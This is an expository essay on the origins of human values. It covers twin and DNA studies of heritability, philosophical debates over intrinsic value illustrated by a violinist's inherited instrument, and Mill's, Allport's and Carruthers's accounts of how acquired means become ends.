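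The standard method divides the differences between people into a genetic part (A), a part due to the environment that twins share (C) and everything else (E). Identical twins share all of A and C, so their correlation gives A + C = 0.5. Fraternal twins share half of A and all of C, so theirs gives ½A + C = 0.3. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives ½A = 0.2, so A is 0.4 and C is 0.1. The remaining 0.5 is E, the part that differs even between identical twins. The heritability of respect for tradition in this population would be A, or 0.4.

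Real data can look much like this. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* reports correlations of 0.51 for identical twins and 0.31 for fraternal twins in a personality trait called self-transcendence, and estimates of 0.40 for genes and 0.11 for shared environment. The simple calculation fails for another trait in the study, persistence, in which identical twins correlated at 0.56 and fraternal twins at only 0.11. Doubling the difference gives a genetic share of 0.90, which is larger than the identical twins' entire correlation, and leaves a shared environment of −0.34. The study's statistical model, which does not allow negative shares, gave 0.52 and zero. The estimates are also imprecise. The genetic share for cooperativeness was 0.38, but its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.19 to 0.57, even with more than 800 pairs.

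*Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* describes several assumptions that the method depends on. Twins must be representative of other people in the trait. Identical twins' environments must be no more alike than fraternal twins' environments in ways that affect the trait. The effect of a person's genes must not depend much on the environment, and parents must not tend to choose partners who resemble them in the trait.

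Small failures can matter. In the example, suppose that people treat identical twins more alike and that this adds 0.05 to their correlation. Without it they would correlate at 0.45, and the genetic share would be 0.3 instead of 0.4. If instead traditional people marry one another, so that fraternal twins share 60 per cent of the relevant genetic differences, the original correlations would imply a genetic share of 0.5 and no influence of shared environment. The first error makes the estimated genetic share too high and the second makes it too low, and the correlations alone aren't enough to tell which of them is present.

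Culture is a further difficulty, because parents pass on beliefs as well as genes. As *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains, a family model that allows for cultural inheritance may be unable to distinguish it from genetic inheritance without data on relatives raised apart.

### What the twin studies have found

Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analysis of the heritability of human traits*, combined fifty years of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits, 2,748 publications and more than 14 million twin pairs. According to *Missing compared to what?*, the average heritability was 0.49 and the average share for common environment was 0.17. The 51 per cent not attributed to genes includes measurement error and random events in development, such as mutations in only one twin, as well as environment. If someone ticks the wrong box on a questionnaire,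 the method counts the mistake as part of E, the non-shared environment. Danielle Posthuma, one of the researchers, therefore oversimplified in *Polderman & Posthuma publish largest twin study ever* when she said that this 51 per cent is environment.

The average tells us little about values in particular, since the traits include diseases and bodily measurements. It was also not very surprising. According to *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*, Loehlin and Nichols, who studied twins' abilities, personalities and interests in 1976, had already remarked on the "curious uniformity" of the gap between identical and fraternal pairs. If nearly every measured trait is heritable, finding that a value is heritable does little to distinguish it from a taste in hobbies. Eric Turkheimer's "first law" of behavioural genetics is that all such traits are heritable, but he was ambivalent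 about the new analysis in *The Heritability of Everything* (2015).

Twin studies of values provide more direct evidence. *Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviews all the published studies, grouping their results according to Schwartz's theory. In most studies and for most values, identical twins resembled each other more than fraternal twins did. *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values* (Knafo and Spinath) reports on 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, whose answers also suggested a genetic contribution. These studies rely on questionnaires, so they measure people's stated ideals, not their urges.

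The results for political attitudes are less uniform. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (2025) compares twins, siblings, parents and spouses on two attitudes. Right-wing authoritarianism is, roughly, a willingness to obey established authorities and punish people who break with convention, and social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to rank above others. Genes seemed to contribute about equally to both overall. Parents also seemed to pass on authoritarianism through the environment, but not social dominance to any significant degree. Spouses resembled each other more in authoritarianism as well, which makes the assumption that people choose partners without regard to the trait particularly doubtful for authoritarianism.

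Miller lists religious ideology among the heritable values, but it matters what is being measured. Which religion people belong to depends heavily on where and among whom they grew up, while how devout they are compared with others around them may depend more on temperament. A twin study in one country could find that devotion is highly heritable without explaining why the devout people there are Catholics and not Muslims.

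### What DNA studies add

Geneticists can now search the genomes of large numbers of people for variants associated with a trait. They add up the variants' many tiny effects into a polygenic score, which predicts how much of the trait a person will have. For many traits, heritability estimated from DNA has been well below the estimates from twin studies, a gap called "missing heritability". Geneticists disagree about how much of the gap comes from variants that the DNA methods miss and how much from twin estimates that were too high.

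Burt (2023), in *Challenging the utility of polygenic scores for social science*, draws attention to the problem of environmental confounding in polygenic scores, in which a genetic variant is correlated with a trait because both are correlated with some feature of people's surroundings. For example, if a variant is common in a region where most people are farmers who respect tradition, it will predict respect for tradition even if it has no effect on the brain.

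Comparing siblings removes much of this confounding. Brothers and sisters share a home and a region, and each inherits a random selection of their parents' variants. If the sibling with the higher score is also the more traditional one, the score probably reflects a genetic effect. For behavioural traits, comparisons within families have often found smaller effects than comparisons between strangers. There is still little such evidence about the values that interest us most. When a commenter asked Miller in 2022 for genomic studies of political, religious and moral values, he agreed that there were no very good ones yet.

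*The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) compared people's values with their polygenic scores for neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distress. Schwartz arranges his values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. The link between the score and the values rose and fell in a smooth wave around this circle. We might expect this pattern if people inherit a temperament that makes some ideals more attractive and their opposites less so, which does not require a separate set of genes for each ideal.

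### Why heritable doesn't mean innate

Heritability concerns differences between people, so it can be low for a trait that genes build and high for one that people learn. Genes give almost everyone ten fingers, but most people who have fewer lost them in accidents, so the heritability of finger number is low. A fear that everyone had to the same degree would show no heritability, even if it were entirely innate.

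Playing basketball, on the other hand, may well be heritable, partly because height is, but that wouldn't show that some people are born wanting to play. In reply to an earlier critic, Turner gave the example of mathematical skill, which is heritable although our ancestors had no need of algebra. He suggested that genes might affect how well certain regions of the brain learn, and that people happen to use those regions for mathematics. If violin playing were heritable in Mara's town, the genes involved might affect finger control, musical ear or patience with repetition, and in a country without violins they would influence other activities instead.

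A heritability estimate is also specific to the population studied. If every child in a town had the same upbringing, genes would account for a larger share of any remaining differences, so heritability would rise even though nobody's genes had changed. Even for diseases, estimates vary between datasets. *Mapping the heritability of disease* (2026) found an average of 0.445 in Danish twins, compared with 0.593 in the earlier meta-analysis.

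In reply to Miller, Pope said that before looking at the research in any detail he would have guessed that genes account for about half of the differences in people's values. Shard theory, as he understood it, is about how genes exert their influence, and it excludes only extreme genetic determinism. He saw no reason for everyone to find the same things equally rewarding. He argued that breeders could not have produced tame foxes unless foxes already differed genetically in their reward systems. If one child finds company more rewarding than another does, the two may learn quite different values from similar experiences.

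Miller had also argued that shard theory predicts that heritability will fall as people grow up and accumulate experience, whereas for many traits it rises. Pope answered that the reward system continues to influence what people learn throughout their lives. Adults can also choose their surroundings. A boy who likes order may have to put up with a chaotic household, but as an adult he can join the army, and his genes will then have more influence on how he lives. This answer is plausible, but heritability does not rise for every trait. In the study of authoritarianism, differences between people grew after adolescence because of environments that twins shared with each other but not with their other siblings.

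So heritability neither refutes nor supports Turner's argument and the theory he built on it, because the theory is compatible with almost any moderate heritability estimate. The evidence does rule out the view that people begin with the same dispositions and differ in their values only because of what happened to them.

### Children who grow up in one house

The environment that children share when they grow up together usually has a modest influence on how they differ from other people as adults, according to *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, although attitudes may be an exception. This shared environment accounts for 10% of the differences between people in the worked example, and for an average of 17% in Polderman and colleagues' analysis. If parents gave children their values mainly by praising some things and punishing others, as many people assume, children who grew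 up together should be considerably more alike than their genes would predict, and these percentages should be higher.

Similar values within a family are weaker evidence for the influence of upbringing than they look. Psychologists questioned 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11 and their biological parents, and found that the children's values resembled their parents' mainly because they shared genes. They found no evidence that parental influence added to the resemblance. Most of the differences between children came from influences that family members did not share.

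This doesn't mean that parents have no effect, because the method counts as shared environment only what makes twins more alike. Suppose Mara had a twin brother, and their father praised both of them for playing. She loved the praise, but her brother hated being compared with her and gave up music for football. Their father would have influenced both children deeply, but the method would count his influence under E, along with mistakes on the questionnaire. Twin studies within one country also can't measure the effect of what all its families have in common. If every parent in the country taught their children to despise theft, and every child learned to, there would be no differences for the method to explain.

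With these qualifications, upbringing can still matter, but anyone who explains Mara's values by her father's smiles has to say why the same smiles in the same house would affect her brother so differently. The answer might be a difference in temperament, a friend, a teacher or an accident. They also have to separate the effect of the father's lessons from that of his genes. If he was musical himself, Mara could have got her love of playing from either.

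## What "intrinsic" means when it is said of a value

Mara may say that playing the violin has intrinsic value, whether she owes her love of playing to her father's genes or to his lessons. That could mean at least four things. She may mean that she values playing for its own sake. She may mean that playing is good because of its internal properties alone, those it has apart from its relations to other things. She may mean that it is good whatever anyone thinks of it. Or she may mean that her love of music is inborn, as when people say that curiosity is intrinsic to human nature.

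None of these meanings entails the next, though it is easy to slide between them. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, gives the example of a child who values a tattered teddy bear for its own sake, although the bear has no worth. The child's love doesn't make the bear good, let alone good because of its internal properties.

Something can also be good because of its internal properties alone even though its goodness depends on what someone thinks. Suppose Ruth has worth only because she values herself. Her worth depends on nothing outside her, so she would have it even if nothing else existed, but she would lose it if she stopped valuing herself. Langton takes this possibility from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who came to think that human beings confer worth on themselves. Korsgaard may be wrong about where people get their worth, but her view is coherent, which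 is enough to show that being good because of internal properties alone doesn't entail being good regardless of what anyone thinks.

Something can have worth regardless of anyone's opinion, even if people aren't born valuing it. Penicillin, for example, could have cured infections for thousands of years before anyone discovered it. An inborn like or dislike also doesn't make its object good or bad, so people's inborn dislike of bitter tastes doesn't make black coffee bad.

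### Moore and the test of isolation

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore thought that people who call goodness "objective" usually want it to be intrinsic, not just independent of opinion. He argued for this in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* (1922) by imagining a theory on which one type of human being is "better" than another if evolution tends to increase its numbers. This would make goodness objective, since nobody's feelings determine which type is spreading. But in other circumstances evolution might favour the other type, and then the same people would be worse without having changed at all. Moore expected those who insist that goodness is objective to reject this theory as firmly as they reject the theory that goodness is a matter of feeling.

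Others have used the idea of goodness that is objective but not intrinsic. Green (1996) argues that most of the value in nature is independent of human interests but extrinsic.

Moore called a kind of value intrinsic if whether a thing has it, and how much, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing". The same thing therefore cannot have this value in one set of circumstances and lack it in another, and an exact copy must have it to the same degree. This "must" is stronger than a law of nature. If a law of nature made everybody enjoy a certain tune, every exact copy of the tune would please everybody too, but under different laws it might please nobody. Moore compared intrinsic goodness with colour, because a patch exactly like a yellow patch would be yellow in any universe. He admitted that he did not know what sort of necessity the "must" expressed, since he couldn't see how to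 derive it from logic.

He also thought that intrinsic worth could never depend on anyone's feelings. If Mara's liking for a tune made it good, an exact copy of the tune in a universe without Mara would not be good. This reasoning works for tunes and violins, but it fails for Ruth, because an exact copy of Ruth would value herself in any universe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this definition with a test that Moore proposed in 1903. To find out whether something has intrinsic value, we imagine that it exists "in absolute isolation" and ask whether its existence would be good. Money fails the test, because coins would be only bits of metal in a universe with nothing to buy. Moore rejected the view that pleasure is the only good because it implies something he found absurd, that a world containing nothing but pleasure would be better than one with slightly less pleasure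 but also knowledge, love, beauty to enjoy and moral qualities.

To apply the test to Mara's playing, we have to decide what to isolate. A beautiful sound that nobody hears may not seem worth much. Moore allowed for this because he thought a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. His example was awareness of a beautiful object, which he thought had great worth even though awareness alone and the object alone have little. So Mara could imagine a universe that contains only a person making and enjoying beautiful music. If that universe seems good to her, she has some evidence that the worth of playing doesn't come only from the wedding fees or from how calm she feels after work.

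Elizabeth Anderson argued that this way of thinking had misled Moore and his circle. In her view, they withdrew into private life to contemplate isolated objects and overlooked goods such as meaningful work, athletic achievement, justice and freedom. In *Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value*, Bradley (2006) considers her attack unjustified, and we can imagine a whole just society in isolation. But the test works badly for anything whose worth might lie in its connection to something else. Mara treasures her father's violin because it was his, but if we imagine it as the only thing that ever existed, it never had an owner.

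### Korsgaard's two distinctions

Philosophers have often treated "intrinsic" as the opposite of "instrumental". Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that this merges two distinctions. The distinction between ends and means concerns how people value things. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness concerns whether a thing has its worth in itself or gets it from another source. The table combines the two distinctions, and some of its examples come from Langton.

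| | Its worth is intrinsic | Its worth is extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone values it for its own sake** | A friend whom Mara loves for herself | The old violin, which Mara treasures because it was her father's |
| **Someone values it as a means** | A person whom a schemer uses to advance his plans | The money that Mara spends on food |

The examples assume that people have intrinsic worth and that the violin has some kind of worth. The schemer shows that a person can value something in a way that doesn't match its worth.

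If we read both distinctions as about worth, one of the four cells is empty, because nothing can be good as a means because of its internal properties alone. A knife's sharpness is internal to it, but the knife would be useless in a world with nothing to cut. The dispute is then whether anything can be worth valuing for its own sake because of its relations to other things.

Korsgaard, drawing on Kant, argued that an end can be good because someone takes an interest in it, so its goodness has a source outside it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply in *A Distinction in Value* that this confuses what confers worth on a thing with the features its worth rests on. They compare it to chess, where a move is legal because of where the pieces stand, even though the players' conventions make such moves legal. Similarly, people's preferences might confer worth on a tune, but if people prefer it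 for its sound, its worth rests on its sound. Moore's opponents therefore need a case in which the worth itself rests on something outside the object.

### The pen, the dress and the violin

Historical objects seem to provide such cases. Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, argued that philosophers should at least leave open the possibility that value of this kind depends partly on a thing's relations. His best-known example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, the 1863 order that declared enslaved people in the rebelling states free. Kagan thought the pen's part in history might give it more value than an ordinary pen. Bradley reports his suggestion that destroying it might "diminish the value of the world as such", even if we ignore its usefulness to historians, collectors and museums.

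Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen use the example of a dress that admirers of Diana, Princess of Wales, value because it was hers. They point out that a wish to feel connected to her can help *cause* the admirers' attitude to the dress without making them value it only as a means to that connection. They compare the dress to a wilderness that people value because no human has touched it. People could go on valuing the wilderness even if nobody could ever visit it, so they don't value it only as a way of coming into contact with untouched nature.

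Mara's violin allows us to state the argument in steps:

1. Her father's violin is worth valuing for its own sake.
2. An exact copy that never belonged to him would not have the same worth.
3. The violin and the copy have the same internal properties.
4. If the violin's worth depended on its internal properties alone, the copy would have the same worth.
5. So the violin is worth valuing for its own sake partly because of something outside it.

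Moore's definition supplies the fourth step. The second step does not require the violin to be irreplaceable. In *Engaging with the Past*, Matthes questions the common assumption that things valued for their history are irreplaceable. If a thief took the violin, Mara might find some consolation in keeping her father's bow, but the copy would still be no substitute.

The first step is harder to defend, since Mara could be wrong to value the violin for its own sake. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman raised a similar doubt about rare stamps. A stamp's usefulness for sending letters depends on its relations to other things, and nobody thinks this makes it worth valuing for its own sake, so he asked why its rarity should be different. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that the same question arises about internal properties, since some of those make a thing worth valuing for its own sake and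 others don't. Only a theory of which things are good could settle which properties do.

Langton's example of a wedding ring raises another difficulty. Rudolph values his ring for the sake of his marriage, not for its own sake. Yet the ring isn't merely a means, because he doesn't value it only for its effects, such as reminding him of his wife. If Mara values the violin for the sake of her father in this way, the first step misdescribes her attitude. The same objection applies to the dress, because Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen themselves say that its worth comes from Diana's importance. The wilderness is a better example for their purpose, because there is no admired person its worth could come from.

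Whether or not these doubts are justified, a theory that sorts everything people care about into useful tools and things good in themselves has no category for the violin.

### Whether the worth belongs to the object or to a fact

Moore's defenders can accept that history matters and still say that all final worth is intrinsic. They propose that the worth belongs to a fact about the violin, such as the fact that a violin that belonged to Mara's father exists, rather than to the violin itself. Because her father is part of that fact, the fact contains everything on which its worth depends. The exact copy is no longer a problem, because the fact about the copy is a different fact.

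In *From an Axiological Standpoint*, Tucker argues for moving the worth from the object to the fact. If both had worth, we would count the same worth twice, so we have to choose. He prefers the fact because we can explain its worth without looking any further. Suppose Linus and Sally's friendship is good only if it makes them happy. Then we should say that their *happy friendship* is good, a description that already includes the condition.

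Tucker also argues that only a state of affairs can be an end, because an end is something a person can try to bring about. Someone can aim to listen to Lucy or learn from her, but cannot aim at Lucy. He concludes in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* that Lincoln's pen and Diana's dress cannot have final value. The coat in the title is a mink coat, which Korsgaard thought people might value for its own sake on condition that it is useful.

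Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen agree that objects are not goals, and say that "for its own sake" expresses what they mean better than "as an end". They object to moving the worth from an object to the fact that it exists, mainly because they think this gets the explanation backwards. If it is good that an untouched wilderness exists, this is because the wilderness is worth something.

They also find it hard to say which fact is supposed to have the value. Someone can think that Diana's dress deserves protection without thinking that its existence makes the world better. Perhaps what matters is that the dress continues to exist now that it has been made, or only that nobody destroys it on purpose. Choosing the fact that the dress belonged to Diana doesn't help either, because that fact is a strange thing to treasure. The same choice would be odd for Mara. If the violin burned, it would still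 be true that it had belonged to her father, but she would have lost what she cared about.

The proposal appeals mainly to those who think the right response to anything good is to prefer it or bring it about. Preferences do seem to be about states of affairs, since someone who prefers an apple to an orange prefers having or eating the apple. But people also love, respect, cherish and protect, and they usually direct these responses at people and things. Tucker accepts that his worry about counting twice may not be decisive. The worry shows that we should count the worth only once, but someone who assigns it to the violin and none to the fact also does that.

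### Two kinds of worth

Bradley thinks much of this dispute arises because followers of Moore and followers of Kant use "intrinsic value" for two different concepts. Followers of Moore want to rank lives, outcomes and worlds from best to worst, so they need a kind of worth that comes in degrees, can be negative, and makes the world better when there is more of it. They usually attribute it to states of affairs, such as someone's being happy, and think we have reason to promote it.

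Followers of Kant want to explain how we ought to treat people, and perhaps animals and objects. The worth they have in mind calls for respect. It belongs to the person or thing and can't be negative. It doesn't usually come in degrees, so a brilliant surgeon has no more of it than a fruit seller. Not every philosopher in either tradition accepts all of its requirements, but the two sets are hard to combine in one concept.

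Noah Lemos, who belongs to Moore's tradition, imagined a world full of permanently unconscious people. He thought that their existence would not make that world good, and inferred that persons have no intrinsic value. Bradley replies that a follower of Kant can agree that their existence would not make the world good and still hold that we should treat them with respect.

He also denies that the worth of a state of affairs comes from the worth of whoever is in it. It is better for Jane to be extremely happy for ten years than to be mildly happy for ten seconds. Jane is part of both states, so her worth as a person can't explain the difference. This counts against Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's claim that the worth of such states derives from the things in them, at least if that claim is general.

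Kant's views give Bradley some support. Kant wrote that every rational being has a worth "above all price". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if this were the kind of worth that makes worlds better, our world would seem to be the best possible one simply because it contains rational beings, and Kant denied that it is. He also thought that a world of good but unhappy people could be better, so he needed a way of ranking worlds in addition to his idea of respect.

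Bradley suggests that Lincoln's pen may deserve to be treated in a certain way without making the world any better. Mara's violin fits this description well. She might risk a good deal to save it from a burning house, but she wouldn't think the world would have been better if her father had owned a dozen of them.

But this solution saves Moore's principle only for states of affairs. If the pen deserves care because Lincoln used it, its worth still rests on a relation, so the argument from the exact copy succeeds for worth of the Kantian kind. Tucker thinks states of affairs matter most, because value theory has traditionally been about lives, outcomes and worlds. Kagan asks why worth that rests on internal properties should interest us more than worth that rests on relations. His question is hard to answer for someone deciding what to care about. Mara may want to know whether the violin deserves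 her care, but it makes little difference to her whether the reason lies in the violin's internal properties.

### Causes of caring and reasons to care

To say that playing the violin is worth valuing for its own sake is to say that playing *merits* a certain attitude. Many philosophers go further and define intrinsic goodness as what it is fitting to value for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known problem for this definition, in which a demon will make you suffer terribly unless you value him for his own sake. You have an excellent reason to value him if you can, even though he is not good.

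The demon's threat makes it beneficial to value something, but doesn't show that the thing deserves to be valued. Evolutionary explanations of values often concern such benefits. They may explain why caring about a parent's approval spread, but they don't show whether that approval is worth having for its own sake.

An account of how Mara learned to love playing also differs from what she would say is good about it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen observe that when people act for the sake of something, they give its features as their reasons, while their own desires stay in the background. If someone asks Mara what is good about playing, she will mention the sound or the satisfaction of mastering a difficult piece. She will not mention that her father's smiles made her reach for the violin more often, although this may be true and may explain much of how she came to love playing.

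The old violin is more confusing because here she does mention her father. But "it was his" describes the violin's history, and it is her reason for keeping the violin. If she missed him after he died and found comfort in the violin, that would be part of her own history and would help explain why she came to feel as she does. The two histories overlap, so a listener could easily mistake one for the other.

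A claim that something is good whatever anyone thinks goes further still, since it also covers people who don't care about the thing. Langton discusses Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian student of Kant's work who wrote to him in 1791 after a love affair ended. In a later letter she told him that nothing attracted her any more. If happiness is good only because people choose it, as Korsgaard's theory seems to imply, then it had no worth for Maria once she stopped wanting it. Langton thinks happiness would still have been good for her, and most people would probably agree.

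In a more recent manuscript, *The Natural History of the Good* (2025), Korsgaard argues that whatever is good must be good *for* someone. Even on that view, something can be good for a person who doesn't want it, as food is good for a sick child who refuses to eat. Philosophers disagree about whether any worth is independent of people's attitudes, and some appeal to evolution to argue that none is. But the claim about Maria still differs from any account of her feelings. Even if a doctor had discovered exactly why she had stopped wanting anything, her friends could still have asked whether happiness would be good for her.

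## How an acquired value can come to be held for its own sake

Mara began playing the violin to please her father, and she now says she plays for the sake of playing. A sceptic might reply that if she learned to want to play as a way of pleasing him, she may still want it for that reason without noticing.

The argument that an acquired value can be final is short:

1. A person values something for its own sake if they care about it now, and not only for what it brings them.
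2. Whether they do depends on their present attitude, including what they would choose, enjoy and regret.
3. People with different histories can have the same present attitude.
4. So the fact that someone first wanted a thing as a means doesn't show that they still want it as a means.

The second step needs defending, because some facts about the present depend on the past. A mark on the skin is a scar only if a wound caused it. But valuing something for its own sake doesn't seem to depend on the past in that way. Suppose Mara's colleague Irene loved the violin from the first time she heard one, although her parents had no interest in music. Both women would play without an audience, and both are miserable when an injury stops them. It would be odd to say that only Irene cares about playing for its own sake. Mara's history gives us a reason to check whether she still wants approval, but we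 can't settle that from her history alone.

The argument shows only that a means can become an end. Whether this actually happens, and how, are questions for psychology.

### Mill on money and virtue

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that people often come to want for its own sake something they first wanted as a means. His simplest example was money. Coins are originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and people want them for what they buy. But some people's desire to own money becomes stronger than their desire to spend it, and can keep growing while their desire for the things it buys fades.

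Mill explained the love of money by association. People so often use money to get what they want that the thought of money becomes pleasant in itself. He said the same of power and fame, although he thought these might also give some immediate pleasure.

He used this explanation to answer critics of his view that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. They pointed out that people also desire virtue. Mill agreed, and added that people can desire it for itself. He thought people at first want virtue only because it leads to pleasure or protects them from pain. A shopkeeper might begin by giving the right change because cheats lose their customers. Years later, she is ashamed at the thought of cheating a tourist who will never come back. Mill would say that honesty has become part of her happiness, as music or health can be, and is no longer only a means to it.

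Mill was glad that people can change in this way. Life would have few sources of happiness if we could enjoy only what we enjoyed at first, and he thought acquired pleasures could last longer than the original ones and even be more intense. He also thought people should love virtue for itself, even though it sometimes does no good, because people who love it this way make others happier overall. The love of money develops in a similar way but often makes people harmful to those around them, so he approved of it only up to a point.

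### Allport's independent motives

The American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, defended a similar idea against psychologists who traced every adult motive to a few instincts. William McDougall, for example, attributed both the collector's enthusiasm for ornaments and the philanthropist's kindness to the parental instinct that he thought moved a mother to care for her children. Allport replied that a motive can grow out of an earlier one and then continue without it, just as modern Athens grew out of the ancient city but doesn't depend on it to keep running. He called this "functional autonomy".

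One of Allport's examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a rich banker but longs for the sea more than ever. In others, a student takes a course because it fits her timetable and becomes absorbed in the subject for life, and a craftsman can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when careful work loses him money. Allport also describes a young mother who doesn't want her baby and looks after it mainly because she fears the neighbours' criticism. She comes to love the child through caring for it. Years later the child is a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, but she stands by him.

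McDougall objected to the idea that repeated activities acquire a driving force of their own. He argued that if practice could turn a means into an end, people should be passionate about walking and getting dressed, which they have practised more than almost anything else. Allport answered that the force comes from skills people are still learning. A toddler walks for the sake of walking, and a new driver is eager to drive, but once these activities are automatic, people do them only as a means to something else. Lasting interests such as science, art and love keep their force because nobody perfects them.

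This explains why Mara always wants to learn a harder piece, but not why she also loves a lullaby she has played perfectly for twenty years. It also doesn't explain why the banker misses the sea, since the sea isn't a skill he left unfinished. Allport's answer to McDougall probably describes one way a means can become an end, and there may be others.

Allport supported his everyday examples with experiments on animals. In one, Willard Olson put an irritating coating on rats' ears twice, four days apart. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no irritation, but the rats were still scratching far more than untreated rats. Allport counted this as functional autonomy, along with human phobias, tics and cravings for alcohol. All of these outlast their original causes. But we wouldn't say that the rats *valued* scratching, so valuing something must involve more than persistence.

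### Testing whether a means has become an end

The natural test is to take away the original benefit and see whether the person still cares. Mara still plays, though her father has died. When we can't take the benefit away, we can imagine it gone. *Valuism* (Greenberg and Ace, 2023), an essay about living by one's own values, suggests asking whether you would still value something if it had no other good consequences. In its example, Althea thinks she values freedom for its own sake. She then realises that she wouldn't care about it if free people were no happier, so she actually values other people's happiness for its own sake.

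Greenberg and Ace think probably nobody values money for itself. They ask us to imagine money that buys nothing, brings no power, prestige or good feelings, and can't be burned for warmth. Such money would be worthless to us. This seems to contradict Mill, but a miser could agree that such money is worthless and still be a miser. He loves having a fortune that *could* buy a castle, although he will never buy one. If we imagine that his banknotes are mere paper, we take away the thing he loves as well as its benefits. The test is reliable only if removing the benefits leaves the thing itself unchanged.

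The test can also mislead when a new benefit has replaced the old one. The banker no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he may want to sail because it calms him. If so, sailing is still a means, now to calm. As with Mara's old violin, we can check by asking whether he would accept a substitute, here another way of becoming calm.

Habit is a more common problem, because people can keep doing something from habit without valuing it. A retired baker may go on getting up at four in the morning with no bread to bake, although he sees nothing good about the hour. Mill distinguished desire from will, and thought that will begins in desire but can continue by habit after the desire has gone. He said that instead of willing a thing because we desire it, "we often desire it only because we will it". He added that we have no reason to think something is good in itself just because it results from habit.

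How people respond to an obstacle can help distinguish a habit from a value. If the baker's new flat is too dark for early rising, he will probably feel out of sorts for a few weeks and then sleep later. If Mara's violin breaks, she will borrow another, and if her neighbours complain, she will look for somewhere else to practise. Allport made a related claim that interests lead people to seek out whatever suits those interests. In experiments he describes, people with strong artistic interests noticed and remembered more items about art in a newspaper.

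But people with an addiction also overcome obstacles, sometimes ingeniously. The difference may lie in how people judge their own desires. A man with a craving for alcohol might gladly take a pill that removed it, as Allport's patients would surely have done for their phobias, while Mara would be horrified by a pill that removed her love of music. This isn't conclusive either, because some people are proud of their addictions and others are ashamed of their deepest loves. Continued choice, feeling and approval together, without the original benefit, make it reasonable to say that a means has become an end.

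A person can also fail the test while valuing something for its own sake. After her father's death, Mara might have found that she couldn't bear to play. That could have meant she had only ever played for him, or that she loved playing but grief had made it too painful.

### Why people might internalise norms

Mill and Allport describe slow changes that happen as a person repeats an activity. Carruthers thinks people can also acquire final values much faster, by taking on the beliefs of the people around them. His main example is an internalised norm, a social rule that a person follows for its own sake and not only to avoid punishment.

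For most of human history, people lived in small groups whose members largely agreed on what one must and must not do. Those who broke the rules lost their reputation and other people's help, and in serious cases the group might drive them out or kill them. Carruthers thinks that obeying the rules only to avoid these penalties would have worked badly. Other people would probably notice that the person's commitment wasn't genuine, and the person would have to be constantly on guard and would be more likely to break a rule when tempted.

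Suppose a hunter shares his meat only when someone is watching. He must keep track of who might have seen him on the way home, and one mistake could lose him his neighbours' trust. A hunter who would be ashamed to keep the meat doesn't have this problem. Selection could therefore have favoured people who came to care about their group's rules for their own sake. The argument is plausible, although successful swindlers show that people don't always detect false commitment. The difficulty of staying on guard may be a stronger reason than the risk of being found out.

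In *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, Carruthers proposes that internalisation begins when a child learns that the group forbids an act. On this account, believing that an act is forbidden includes believing that it would be bad to do it, and in humans, believing that something is bad tends to make it *feel* bad. The child therefore begins to dislike the act itself, and other people's approval and disapproval strengthen this feeling over time.

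Carruthers thinks reward and punishment alone would be too slow, because young children quickly learn their group's rules and protest when other children break them. In this account, belief lets children start quickly, and reward adds to its effect. Rigoli also combines several ways of learning in *Cultural Incentive Learning* (2025), and argues that imitation preserves a group's older values while other kinds of learning change them.

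Beliefs have little effect on what people see, because people need to notice obstacles they don't expect. Beliefs influence feelings much more, and selection may have favored this because it is often hard to tell from one's own experience whether something is good. A child can't taste whether a food will keep her healthy through the winter. Her group may have learned this over generations, so it is useful for her to start liking what they think is good. The same process would also lead children to adopt their group's mistakes. Carruthers observes that norms can sustain even harmful customs, such as female genital cutting.

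### Can believing that something is good make it feel good?

Carruthers's explanation depends on the claim that beliefs about value change feelings, and some of his evidence comes from placebos. In one analysis, people who took a placebo for depression improved by 40 per cent or more. According to other estimates, placebo effects and spontaneous recovery together account for up to 80 per cent of the benefit of treatment for depression and similar conditions. We can't tell from these figures how much the patients' beliefs contributed, because some patients would have recovered anyway.

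In a trial, Yoni Ashar and colleagues tested the effect of belief more directly. They encouraged people with chronic back pain that had no known physical cause to think of the pain as a false alarm produced by the brain rather than a sign of injury. These people's pain fell much more than that of patients who received usual care or knowingly took a placebo, and the benefit was still large a year later.

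Some placebo effects do not come from belief. If doctors secretly reduce the dose of a painkiller until the pill contains no drug, patients may still feel relief, even after they have been told. The body seems to have learned to respond to the pill, and Carruthers distinguishes this effect from those his theory explains.

*How context alters value* (Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 30 people tasted wine while lying in a brain scanner. They saw a price before each taste and didn't know that the same wines came with different prices. On average, they rated the wine's pleasantness at 5.21 when the price was €18 and 4.19 when it was €3. It made no difference whether they had to pay for the wine.

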